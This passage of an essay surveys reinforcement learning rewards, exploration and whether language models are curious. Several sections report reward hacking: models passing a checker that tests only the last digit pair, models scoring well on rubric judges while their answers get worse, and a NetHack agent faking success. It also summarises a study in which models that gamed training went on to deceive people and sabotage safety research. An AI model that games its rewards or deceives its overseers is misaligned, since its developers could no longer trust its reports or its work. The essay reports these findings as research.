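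They could repair the check because they had found the trick. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a small puzzle to show why finding such tricks can be hard. A model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving an answer of twelve digits, each of them 1 or 2. The checker tests only the last pair. A random guess has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being entirely right but a 1 in 4 chance of passing the check. A wrong answer that ends in the right pair earns the same reward as a correct answer, so a developer can't tell them apart from the rewards alone, and someone has to audit a sample of full answers.

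Gaming may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Rogero describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to game their training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback stopped this behavior in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks. This resembles Byrnes's prediction that correction would remove the visible signs and leave the problem. Telling the model during training that gaming was allowed worked better, apparently because the model was then following instructions when it cheated. The method has known gaps, and researchers don't fully understand why it helps.

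### Tasks without an automatic check

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. An agent could wait to see how its advice turns out, but real outcomes are slow and noisy. Suppose one exercise plan lowers a user's resting heart rate by one beat a minute more than another, while the monthly average varies by about five beats for unrelated reasons. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about

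2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² ≈ 390

months on each plan, or 65 years for a single user. With 780 users, it would take one month, but the agent would then learn what suits people on average, whereas Sutton wants it to learn about the particular person it is helping.

To get rewards faster, developers usually write a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A language model decides which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the weighted share of items satisfied. In Silver and Sutton's terms, this is again prejudgement, because the answer is scored before anyone acts on it.

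Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this works for questions in medicine and science. They trained a model with 7 billion weights using either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they took the items the judge had newly credited and counted how many a panel of three more capable models unanimously rejected.

| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
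|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the model's reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On a separate medical test, the model had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The most common judging mistake, in about a third of cases, was to credit an answer with two things when it contained only one. If an item required both a solvent and a cooling rate, for example, a judge might accept the solvent alone.

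A better judge reduced these errors but didn't improve the checklist. Judges that used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more points, but its answers were less accurate and less concise. The judges were all language models, so neither group is a perfect standard, but Mahmoud and colleagues show that a model can improve on every item on a checklist while its answers get worse overall.

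Researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding some items at random during training, so that the model never optimises exactly the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to correct faulty checklists before training begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when a model began to exploit them. These methods may help, but the reward still comes from an opinion of the answer rather than from its consequences.

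Users' corrections are closer to what Silver and Sutton have in mind. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, worked with a tool that suggests code to programmers at Tencent Cloud. Raw records of people using it were too full of trial and error to make good training data, so the researchers recorded where each suggestion appeared, waited until the programmer had moved on, and took the code left there as the right answer. Another language model trimmed that code to the length of a useful suggestion. After the tool was trained on these examples, programmers accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up from 25.7%.

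The corrections came from real work, and the results kept improving as the researchers added data. But the model was learning to imitate code that people had finished or approved, so this is also a new supply of human data. The method works because programmers have to fix bad code before they can use it, whereas someone who follows bad fitness advice for three months doesn't leave behind a corrected version of the advice.

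## Does an agent that learns from experience need curiosity of its own?

All the rewards discussed so far are for getting something done, such as improving a user's fitness or writing code that a programmer keeps. An agent might also need a reward for finding something out. Silver and Sutton mention curiosity only once, in a review of older reinforcement learning methods. They list it with optimism (treating untried actions as promising) as a way to stop agents getting stuck in poor routines. They also want new exploration methods that discover behaviours "radically different from human priors". The "intrinsic reward" in one of their footnotes is the adjustable reward built from signals like steps and sleep, and it doesn't reward the agent for learning.

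Patel asked Sutton what a general agent's reward should be. Sutton said the choice was arbitrary, and could be winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel. But he thought the reward should also include a component for "your increasing understanding of your environment", which he called a sort of intrinsic motivation. Patel replied that the agent would learn about the world anyway while doing its task.

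That is true only of knowledge the task requires. If the agent in the chemist's laboratory already gets crystals with ethanol, it has no immediate reason to find out how the compound behaves in acetone. An agent that maximises reward over a long life might still investigate, because the knowledge could be useful later, but it would first have to learn that investigating can increase its reward.

### When reward teaches nothing

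Many developers train language models with an algorithm called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the program scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

The update makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The success gets an A of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight 92% of the time.

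Developers often drop such problems from training because they use computation without teaching the model anything. *ExTra* (2026) criticises DAPO, a popular refinement of GRPO, for discarding hard problems. The model then never practises on the problems where a new idea would help most.

Frequent success can also keep an agent from trying alternatives, as it did with the shopping assistant that never left Amazon. If the laboratory agent uses ethanol in 99 attempts out of 100 and usually gets crystals, 92% of groups of eight attempts won't include acetone. The rewards for ethanol can then make the agent try acetone even less often.

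### How language models lose variety

Researchers measure this loss of variety with entropy, which extends H(p), the information in a pass or fail, to any number of options:

H = −Σ p log p.

With natural logarithms, the entropy of two equally likely options is 0.69. It falls to 0.33 if one option has a probability of 90%, and to 0.06 at 99%.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked the average entropy of each token while training 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and code. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, both figures had passed 93%, so the last two thirds of training contributed less than 7% of either change.

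A simple formula fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy:

R = −a·eᴴ + b,

with a and b fitted for each model and dataset. As entropy approaches zero, accuracy approaches a ceiling of b − a. If a model starts at an entropy of 0.6, it will have made 87% of its possible gain by the time it reaches 0.1.

Entropy falls during training because the choices a model already makes most often tend to be good ones. An update concentrates the probabilities further when a likely token leads to success and spreads them out when a rare token does, but the second case is less common. The same thing can happen to an agent that uses tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

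The formula describes training in which nobody intervenes to preserve entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, added a term to the training objective that took effect whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Their model kept improving on AIME 2024 and finished ahead of one trained without the term. They also found that entropy was a poor guide to accuracy on most tests, although models with lower entropy gave less varied answers. A model can therefore improve while still giving varied answers, though more variety doesn't guarantee better ones.

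Cui and colleagues propose restraining updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation of a training library, one version of this method raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-weight model, but only from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-weight model.

Methods like these keep options open without directing the agent to any of them. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between ethanol and acetone makes more varied choices than someone who always picks ethanol, but isn't necessarily more curious.

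### Rewarding surprise

A curiosity bonus gives exploration a direction:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus.

The designer chooses β, the weight on the bonus. The bonus can depend on how rarely the agent has tried something. AlphaGo Zero's search gave extra credit to moves it had examined less often, so even Silver's best-known case of learning without human data relied on a built-in incentive to explore.

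Another kind of bonus is the world model's prediction error, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991:

bonus = error before learning.

This is the design that gets stuck watching television static, and a broken thermometer with random readings would trap it in the chemist's laboratory. Schmidhuber's second proposal that year was to reward learning progress:

bonus = error before learning − error after learning.

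Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested both in a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each square in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, the pattern was random and changed on every visit. The agents had no task except to explore, and after 35,000 steps the researchers measured how well each agent's world model predicted the fixed patterns:

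| How the agent explored | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Bonus for prediction error | 7.11 |
| Bonus for rarely visited squares | 5.59 |
| Bonus for improvement after one update | 2.94 |
| Random moves | 2.35 |
| Bhaskara and Wang's method | 1.86 |

An agent that predicted medium grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the one rewarded for prediction error had learned essentially nothing about the fixed patterns. Rewarding improvement avoided the worst of the trap but still did worse than moving at random, because the change in error after a single update is a very noisy measure of learning. (Random movement also works unusually well in an open grid without obstacles.)

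Bhaskara and Wang's method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain at each square no matter how long the agent studies it. The bonus is the current error minus this estimate. For static, the two are about equal, so the bonus shrinks to almost nothing. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the half it could learn about, compared with 43% for an agent moving at random.

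This is close to what Sutton described, because the agent earns reward where its understanding can still grow. But the experiment is tiny, and a real laboratory has many sources of error that fall between a fixed pattern and pure noise. The method also doesn't distinguish important knowledge from trivia, so an agent could earn a large bonus by memorising the serial numbers on the chemist's glassware.

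### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Gibberish can act as the static for a language model. A string of random words is very surprising, and no amount of training makes the next random string predictable. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can score higher on novelty measures that take little compute by writing incoherent text. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) reports that a novelty bonus for every token made performance much worse, and instead gives one bonus for the whole answer.

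Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, also reward whole answers. Their bonus B is the average surprise of the answer's tokens, −log p, under the model's own probabilities. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB),

where r is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, α scales the bonus, κ caps it, and ω falls during training. Suppose that ω is 1 and the cap is a quarter of the task reward:

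| Answer | Scaled surprise | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and surprising | 0.5, capped at 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Right and familiar | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Wrong and surprising | 0.5, capped at 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Wrong and familiar | 0.1 | −0.90 |

A wrong answer can never receive a higher reward than a right one, which removes most of the incentive to write gibberish. Unusual right answers get the most encouragement, and confident mistakes get the largest penalty.

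In a test with a 4-billion-weight model, the bonus raised the average over four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2 to 50.6. With 16 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the score rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, a gain of only about two of the 30 problems. The bonus had to shrink during training to raise the average. When ω stayed constant, the average was 48.2, the same as without a bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus high early and then cut it abruptly.

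Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, report a less encouraging result from adding a novelty bonus directly. They used random network distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar inputs, so its error serves as a measure of novelty. With this bonus, the average mathematics score of a model with 1.7 billion weights fell slightly, from 45.6 to 45.1. The bonus also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions to below their levels before training. The reward in these experiments depended only on mathematics, so it didn't reflect the damage elsewhere and couldn't correct it.

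They got better results by separating the explorer from the model they wanted to keep:

1. One or more copies of the model, the explorers, train with the novelty bonus, which they get only for correct answers.
2. A filter keeps the shortest correct answer to each problem, up to 500 answers in all.
3. Another copy, the student, learns to imitate these answers.
4. The student then trains with a reward for correctness alone and becomes the starting point for the next round.

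| Training of the 1.7-billion-weight model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 43.4 |
| Reward for correctness | 45.6 |
| Reward for correctness, four times as many steps | 47.3 |
| Reward for correctness plus novelty | 45.1 |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9 |
| Explorers and students, several rounds | 51.8 |

The student gained far more than the model that got the bonus directly, though both had the same number of reinforcement learning updates. Some of the gain may come from imitating short correct answers rather than from novelty.

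The two papers disagree less than their main results suggest. Dai and colleagues got no overall gain from a constant bonus, and Punjwani and Goldblum don't appear to have gradually reduced the bonus in their direct test. Both results fit the idea that seeking novelty helps a model find solutions but later makes it less reliable at using them.

Dai's bonus measures how improbable a model's words are by its own predictions, and Punjwani and Goldblum's measures how unfamiliar its answers are, so neither is quite what Sutton asked for. A model could earn either bonus by rewording an old hypothesis about crystals, without learning anything new about them. Both papers also concern fairly small models and mathematics problems with known answers, so they can't show whether a bonus would help a model make a discovery.

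Curiosity also adds to the danger of reward gaming. An imperfect reward is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is where a curiosity bonus leads the agent. When choosing among many candidate answers, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore uses the same kind of novelty signal to penalise unfamiliar ones, whose high scores are more likely to be mistakes. This matters a good deal when another language model grades the answers against a checklist, but little when Lean checks them.

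### Borrowing a sense of what is interesting

Novelty and learning progress don't measure whether an experiment is important or trivial. People can often judge this, and they have written a great deal about what they find interesting. In 2023 and 2024, several groups deliberately drew on this inherited curiosity by using language models trained on that writing to guide other agents.

ELLM, by Yuqing Du, Olivia Watkins and colleagues (2023), was an early example. One of its test environments was Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. A language model received a description of the agent's surroundings and possessions and suggested sensible goals, such as chopping a tree or eating a cow. At this stage, instead of the game's own rewards, the agent earned a reward when a description of what it had just done was close enough in meaning to a suggestion. It learned more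 of the game's useful skills than agents that simply sought novelty, many of which spent their time on pointless combinations of actions.

Motif, by Martin Klissarov, Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues (2023), tackled NetHack, a very difficult game in which a player explores a dungeon that is different every time. Llama 2 compared pairs of short messages from the game, such as one about finding a hidden passage and one about bumping into a wall, and chose the more promising event. A smaller network then learned a reward r for each message, so that the probability of choosing event x over event y was

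eʳ⁽ˣ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ˣ⁾ + eʳ⁽ʸ⁾).

A difference of 1 between the two rewards, for example, corresponds to a 73% preference for the option with the higher reward. An agent trained only on these rewards reached a higher game score than an agent trained directly on the score. Llama 2 never played the game, but its general knowledge of what counts as progress in an adventure was enough to provide rewards during the long stretches between points.

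Motif also showed how borrowed interest can combine badly with a task reward. In one task, the agent had to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. It learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations, which could make other monsters look like the Oracle, and the program counted this as success.

OMNI, by Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues (2023), combined interest borrowed from a language model with learning progress. An agent that seeks learning progress alone can waste its time on variations of the same easy task, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI used a language model to judge which tasks would be interesting given what the agent could already do, and favoured those on which the agent was also improving. Agents trained this way learned more than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

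Intelligent Go-Explore, by Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune (2024), builds on Go-Explore, a method that keeps an archive of places an agent has reached, returns it to a promising one and explores from there. The original used hand-written rules to choose places, while the new version uses a language model to choose where to return, what to try next and which discoveries to keep. This works best where a bad choice of direction wastes many steps.

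Later systems gave the language model more to do. OMNI-EPIC (2024) had it write the code for new environments as well as choose among tasks. ONI (2024) collected the language model's judgements while the agent played, whereas Motif needed game messages collected beforehand. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads a description of an environment and writes a program that computes the reward. After a short trial run, automatic checks look for signs that the reward is failing, and the language model can revise the program up to three times.

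### When human interest is a poor guide

Interest borrowed from human text is most useful when the task reward is rare, there are far too many things to try, and people have written about similar situations. NetHack and much ordinary laboratory work meet all three conditions. Before growing any crystals, the chemist's agent could learn from a language model to ignore the serial numbers and pay attention when the solution turns cloudy.

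A language model's guidance is less useful where the literature is thin or skewed. Researchers publish few of their failures, so the model may underrate an experiment whose main value is to show where a method stops working. It may also rate a question as dull because few people with the means to publish ever asked it. Many of these systems also depend on written descriptions, so if a description omits the smell of a solution, the model can't identify that smell as interesting.

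Games like Crafter and NetHack are poor tests for this weakness. People designed them and decided what counts as progress, so a language model with human tastes will do well in them.

Go offers a better test of human taste. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake, but that later helped it win. Based on human games, AlphaGo estimated that a person would play the move about one time in 10,000. An agent that examined only the moves people find interesting would almost certainly have missed it. AlphaGo found it because its search could choose a move people were unlikely to play when that line of play turned out well.

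An agent in a laboratory would need a similar way to overrule the advice it receives. It could follow a language model's suggestions for most of its experiments and choose the rest based on where its own world model was still improving, as in Bhaskara and Wang's grid. To test how much the self-chosen experiments matter, researchers could train a language model only on text from before a known discovery and check how it ranks the experiments that led to that discovery. If it ranks them near the bottom, an agent guided only by that model would probably have missed the discovery.

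## Do language models have curiosity, or only reproduce it?

A chatbot told about the chemist's forty failed flasks may reply that it would love to know what the sludge looked like. This reply would be good evidence of curiosity in a person, but it is poor evidence in a language model because the model learned to write from curious people. To decide whether models are curious, we need an account of what curiosity is and evidence other than what they say about themselves.

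### What having curiosity would take

In 1994, the economist George Loewenstein described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that comes from noticing a gap between what one knows and what one wants to know. Someone who knows three of the 50 American state capitals will probably think of the three they know, while someone who knows 47 will be bothered by the three they don't. Curiosity should therefore grow with knowledge, at least until the gap closes. In 2009, Min Jeong Kang and colleagues found that people were most curious about trivia questions when they had some idea of the answer but weren't sure.

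The philosopher Jane Friedman argues that curiosity is an attitude to a question. The chemist believes a statement, such as "ethanol works", but she is curious about a question, such as "which solvent works?", and treats it as still open. Dennis Whitcomb argues that curiosity is a desire that only knowledge satisfies, so guessing the right solvent wouldn't satisfy her. Peter Carruthers holds that babies and animals can be curious even though they presumably have no concept of knowledge, because a questioning attitude can make a creature look, sniff or listen without any thought about its own mind.

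In the machine-learning account, curiosity is a reward for novelty, surprise or learning. This is easy to apply to a program whose reward someone wrote by hand. It is less useful for a language model, because nobody can tell from the code what drives, if any, its training has produced.

These accounts disagree about feelings and self-knowledge, but they suggest similar behaviour. A curious agent should

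1. look for information when nobody has told it to,
2. aim at what it doesn't know, and not at just anything new,
3. give something up to find out,
4. change as a result, so that it stops asking and uses the answer.

None of this proves that language models have curiosity. A robot vacuum cleaner in an unfamiliar flat heads for the unmapped rooms, uses battery power to reach them and updates its map. Someone who accepts the machine-learning account might call that rudimentary curiosity, but on Loewenstein's account it would depend on whether the robot is bothered by not knowing.

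### Questions nobody asked for

The easiest sign of curiosity to count is how often a model asks questions. Borah and colleagues gave models statements that contained no request, such as one about the social rituals around football in Brazil. A reply counted as curious only if it asked for information, such as which traditions are popular there. Replies that expressed interest and then described the chanting and dancing did not count, which seems right because they didn't seek any information.

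*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) similarly distinguishes questions that express curiosity from other conversational habits, using recorded conversations between people and models. In a study with human participants, reflective and exploratory questions from a model could encourage people to stay curious. Such questions are useful, but they need not come from curiosity, since a teacher's questions have the same effect on a class and the teacher usually knows the answers.

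Questionnaires are even weaker evidence, because a model can learn how curious people describe themselves without learning to act as they do. *Why Did Apple Fall* (2025) based its tests on a standard questionnaire about human curiosity. The models showed a stronger thirst for knowledge than people did, but they tended to choose cautiously in uncertain situations.

Developers also deliberately train models to show curiosity in conversation. *Claude's Character* (2024) lists curiosity among the traits Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Claude wrote sample user messages relevant to a trait, produced several replies in keeping with the list of traits, and ranked the replies by how well they fit. Anthropic then trained Claude on those rankings. So when Claude asks a curious question, it may be showing a manner that its developer chose. The question therefore can't count as a spontaneous sign of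 curiosity, though the training doesn't show that the curiosity is fake, since parents also praise children for asking good questions.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran agents without a user's request. He ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run. Each agent ended every cycle by writing a note to itself, which it received at the start of the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just answered.

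All 18 agents found something to do. Seven took on projects. One run of OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find paths, came up with a "negative pheromone" to mark bad ones, and wrote a program to simulate it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the code itself and found four bugs. Four other agents experimented on themselves. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes first and called this a "fascinating result". The remaining seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in all three of its runs, while GPT-5 and o3 always took on projects.

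This is a poor example of models seeking information unprompted, because the prompt told the agents that they were "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. They also had very little to explore, since they had no web browser or way to run code and could get new facts only from the operator. On average, o3 sent the operator fewer than one message per run, and Claude Sonnet 4 sent about eight. Each model's consistency is also less impressive because Szeider used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, at which a model tends to write much the same thing each time. He thinks the patterns probably reflect the training data.

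### Five buttons

A model that seeks out what it doesn't know should do well on a bandit problem, a standard test of exploration. In this problem, an agent has several buttons that pay out with different unknown probabilities, and it learns about a button only by pressing it.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, used five buttons, of which the best paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. Suppose an agent presses each button once and from then on always presses the one with the best average so far. The best button has a 40% chance of paying nothing on its only trial. The chance that at least one of the other four pays is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. If both happen, the agent never returns to the best button, because a button that has paid even once can't have an average of zero. So this greedy agent misses the best button for good in at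 least

0.4 × 0.87 ≈ 35%

of cases, however long it plays.

GPT-4 behaved much like the greedy agent. With the most basic instructions, in more than 60% of its 500-round runs, it pressed the best button only a handful of times and then never again. Across all the experiments, which also included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the only setup that worked well gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, a table of each button's average so far, and an instruction to reason step by step. It then earned about as much as a standard bandit algorithm. Without the table, it failed even with the hint and the instruction.

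*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examines why language models explore too little. Besides greed, it reports a frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whatever action appears most often in the record, as one might expect from a system trained to continue text. It also describes a knowing-doing gap, where a model fails to act on knowledge it has. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more and narrowed the gap.

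Reinforcement learning has been found to make models' answers less varied, but it can also give a model a habit of exploring, at least on tasks that reward exploration. In a bandit problem, agents that explore early earn more reward, whereas a model that has found a reliable method for a mathematics problem gains nothing by trying another.

### Unfamiliar worlds

Bandit problems have no structure to understand. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) uses a richer task, the game Little Alchemy 2. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines them in pairs to make new elements. The game has 720 elements, and only about 1.3% of the possible pairs produce anything.

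They compared two reasons for choosing an element. One is uncertainty, which they measured as

U = √(log T / (t + 1)),

where T is the number of trials so far and t the number of times the player has used the element. After 100 trials, an unused element scores 2.1 and one used nine times scores 0.7. The other reason is empowerment, the value of whatever a combination might lead to. In this game, "human" leads to 83 further elements and "alien" to just one. A pair with a 50% chance of making a human therefore has an expected value of about 41 new elements, far more than a pair certain to make an alien.

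| Player | Elements found in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

The weaker models relied mostly on uncertainty and hardly used empowerment, whereas people used both. In the larger Llama model, signals related to uncertainty and to the final choice appeared in the first two layers, but the signal most closely related to empowerment did not appear until layer 72. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model in effect settles on a choice before it has computed what a combination could lead to. The result for o1, which reasons at length before it answers, is consistent with this explanation. However, players have published long lists of working combinations online, so o1 may have reproduced some of its discoveries from those lists.

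ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games made for testing AI, avoids this problem. The games are new and come without instructions, so the player must find out what the controls do, how the world works and what the goal is. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own written notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the second setup, on 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who solved the level. On average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

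Any general claim that language models can't explore is therefore out of date. But efficient exploration and curiosity can conflict. The games reward reaching the goal in few moves, so players who spend moves finding out what a switch they don't need does will score lower than those who ignore it. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

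### Choosing experiments

The chemist's problem is closer to the eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing pretraining data, that make up *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). The model under test couldn't write or run code. It described an experiment, a separate coding agent carried it out, and the model read the report and designed the next one. It could repeat this until it had used 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding agent and limits.

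The score compares computing time, so if the best expert needs 40 hours of it to reach a result that the model reaches in 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), while o1 averaged 0.07. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

Part of curiosity seems to be seeking out what one doesn't know. An agent that can predict an experiment's result can skip it and spend the time on one whose result is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from simply repeating the previous score and the unavoidable error from random variation.

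In other ways, the models were less careful than the experts. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much a result varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check how reliable its results were, and it tended to change several things at once.

An AI judge then looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most tuned a known method or combined known parts, and none contained a part that wasn't already in the literature. The same check found no new parts in the experts' submissions, of which 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known parts and 8% substantially changed a known part. The models' results therefore don't prove that models only recombine what people have found.

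The models nearly always had a score to aim at. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models, which then built their own tests. These two models' multipliers fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. Research usually has no ready-made score, so this version is better evidence of how an agent would do in the chemist's laboratory.

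### Paying to know, and changing afterwards

In the trivia experiment, people gave up scarce tokens or waiting time to see the answers they were most curious about. In 2015, Tommy Blanchard and colleagues found that monkeys would also give up part of a drink to learn slightly sooner whether they had won a gamble, though knowing couldn't change the result.

Such experiments separate curiosity from good planning, because the information can't be used to get more reward. The model experiments don't separate the two. A model that presses an unfamiliar button gives up a likely reward, and one that repeats an experiment uses computing time, but either action might bring more reward later. This is evidence of exploration, but it doesn't show whether the model would give up reward for an answer it couldn't use.

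Researchers could test this cheaply. An agent in a simulated laboratory would do a task for points and get a result that contradicted its expectations. It could then give up a few points to open either a file that explains the anomaly or a file of equal length with unrelated facts. The researchers would make clear that the contents of neither file could affect its score. If the agent reliably gave up points for the explanation but not for the unrelated facts, that would be fairly good evidence of curiosity about the question. The researchers would have to repeat the test with models that have had no character training, and without the word "explore" in the instructions.

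It is easier to show that an agent changes as a result. GPT-6 Astra recorded the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game in its own shorthand and used them to plan from then on. But those changes were in its notes and written reasoning, while its weights stayed fixed, as they do for nearly all models in use. Without the notes, it would have to work out the game again.

### Is it worth asking?

The chemist also chose her question. TasteVal doesn't test this, since Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, but several other groups have tried to.

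In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although those two were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the order of the models means little.

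A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 did little written reasoning and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the model may therefore not have given considered opinions. The researchers also agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions, so their judgments are a rather inconsistent standard to compare the model against.

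Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with a question and a research design for answering it. Graders who didn't know the sources compared these proposals with summaries of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading researcher in the field. They preferred GPT-4's design to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but from January 2026 they preferred the designs of almost every leading model. They still usually found Snyder's questions more valuable. The human graders didn't consistently agree about questions, so Hall and Myers wonder whether questions have a fixed quality that a model could learn.

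*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models' research proposals without graders. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers from 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but did much worse on specific approaches. However, a model that proposed a good experiment that nobody else had thought of would score badly, just as AlphaGo's most famous move would have scored badly as a prediction of human play.

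These results suggest that models have learned how to investigate sooner than what to investigate. But they are weak evidence about curiosity, which differs from skill at choosing research questions. A small child can be intensely curious about questions of no scientific interest, and an experienced editor can pick the best proposal in a pile without wanting to know how any of them turns out.

### Whose curiosity is it?

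On the view that a model's curiosity is borrowed, it belongs to the people whose writing the model learned from. Those people wanted to know things, and this shaped the sentences the model learned to continue. An actor playing Marie Curie can speak of radium with longing without caring about it offstage. A model may be even less attached to its role, because a one-line instruction can make it play someone who is bored by chemistry. And since its weights stay fixed, it keeps nothing of today's answer and can ask the same question tomorrow with the same enthusiasm. Sutton's complaint that language models lack goals of their own also supports this view.

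The usual reply is that people inherit their curiosity too. Part of this inheritance is biological. In 2003, Pieter Drent and colleagues reported that they had bred great tits for four generations, selecting them by how quickly the young birds explored an unfamiliar room, and had produced one line of fast explorers and one of slow ones. The fast birds' exploring is still their own, even though they inherited the tendency. Culture also shapes curiosity. Mary Gauvain and colleagues studied records of children's questions in four small communities in Belize, Kenya, Nepal and American Samoa, and found that these children asked for explanations much less often than American children do.

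In 2022, Cédric Colas and colleagues made this kind of inheritance part of a research programme on agents that set their own goals. They follow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that children first use language with other people and later use it to think. An agent that has learned the words for what it can do could recombine them to imagine something it has never seen anyone do, then try it. On this account, using other people's words to decide what to find out is a normal part of being curious. If so, a model's curiosity could be its own even if it came from human text.

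A defender of the borrowed view can accept all this and still see a difference in what gets passed on. The great tit inherits a tendency to explore the room. Children inherit a drive and pick up some ideas from their culture about where to direct it. Colas's agents likewise have a built-in process that makes them practise their goals and learn from the results. Pretraining teaches a model to produce sentences that resemble the corpus, regardless of what resulted from asking the questions in it. The objection is then that nothing in the model functions as a drive, and the origin of its curious behaviour matters less.

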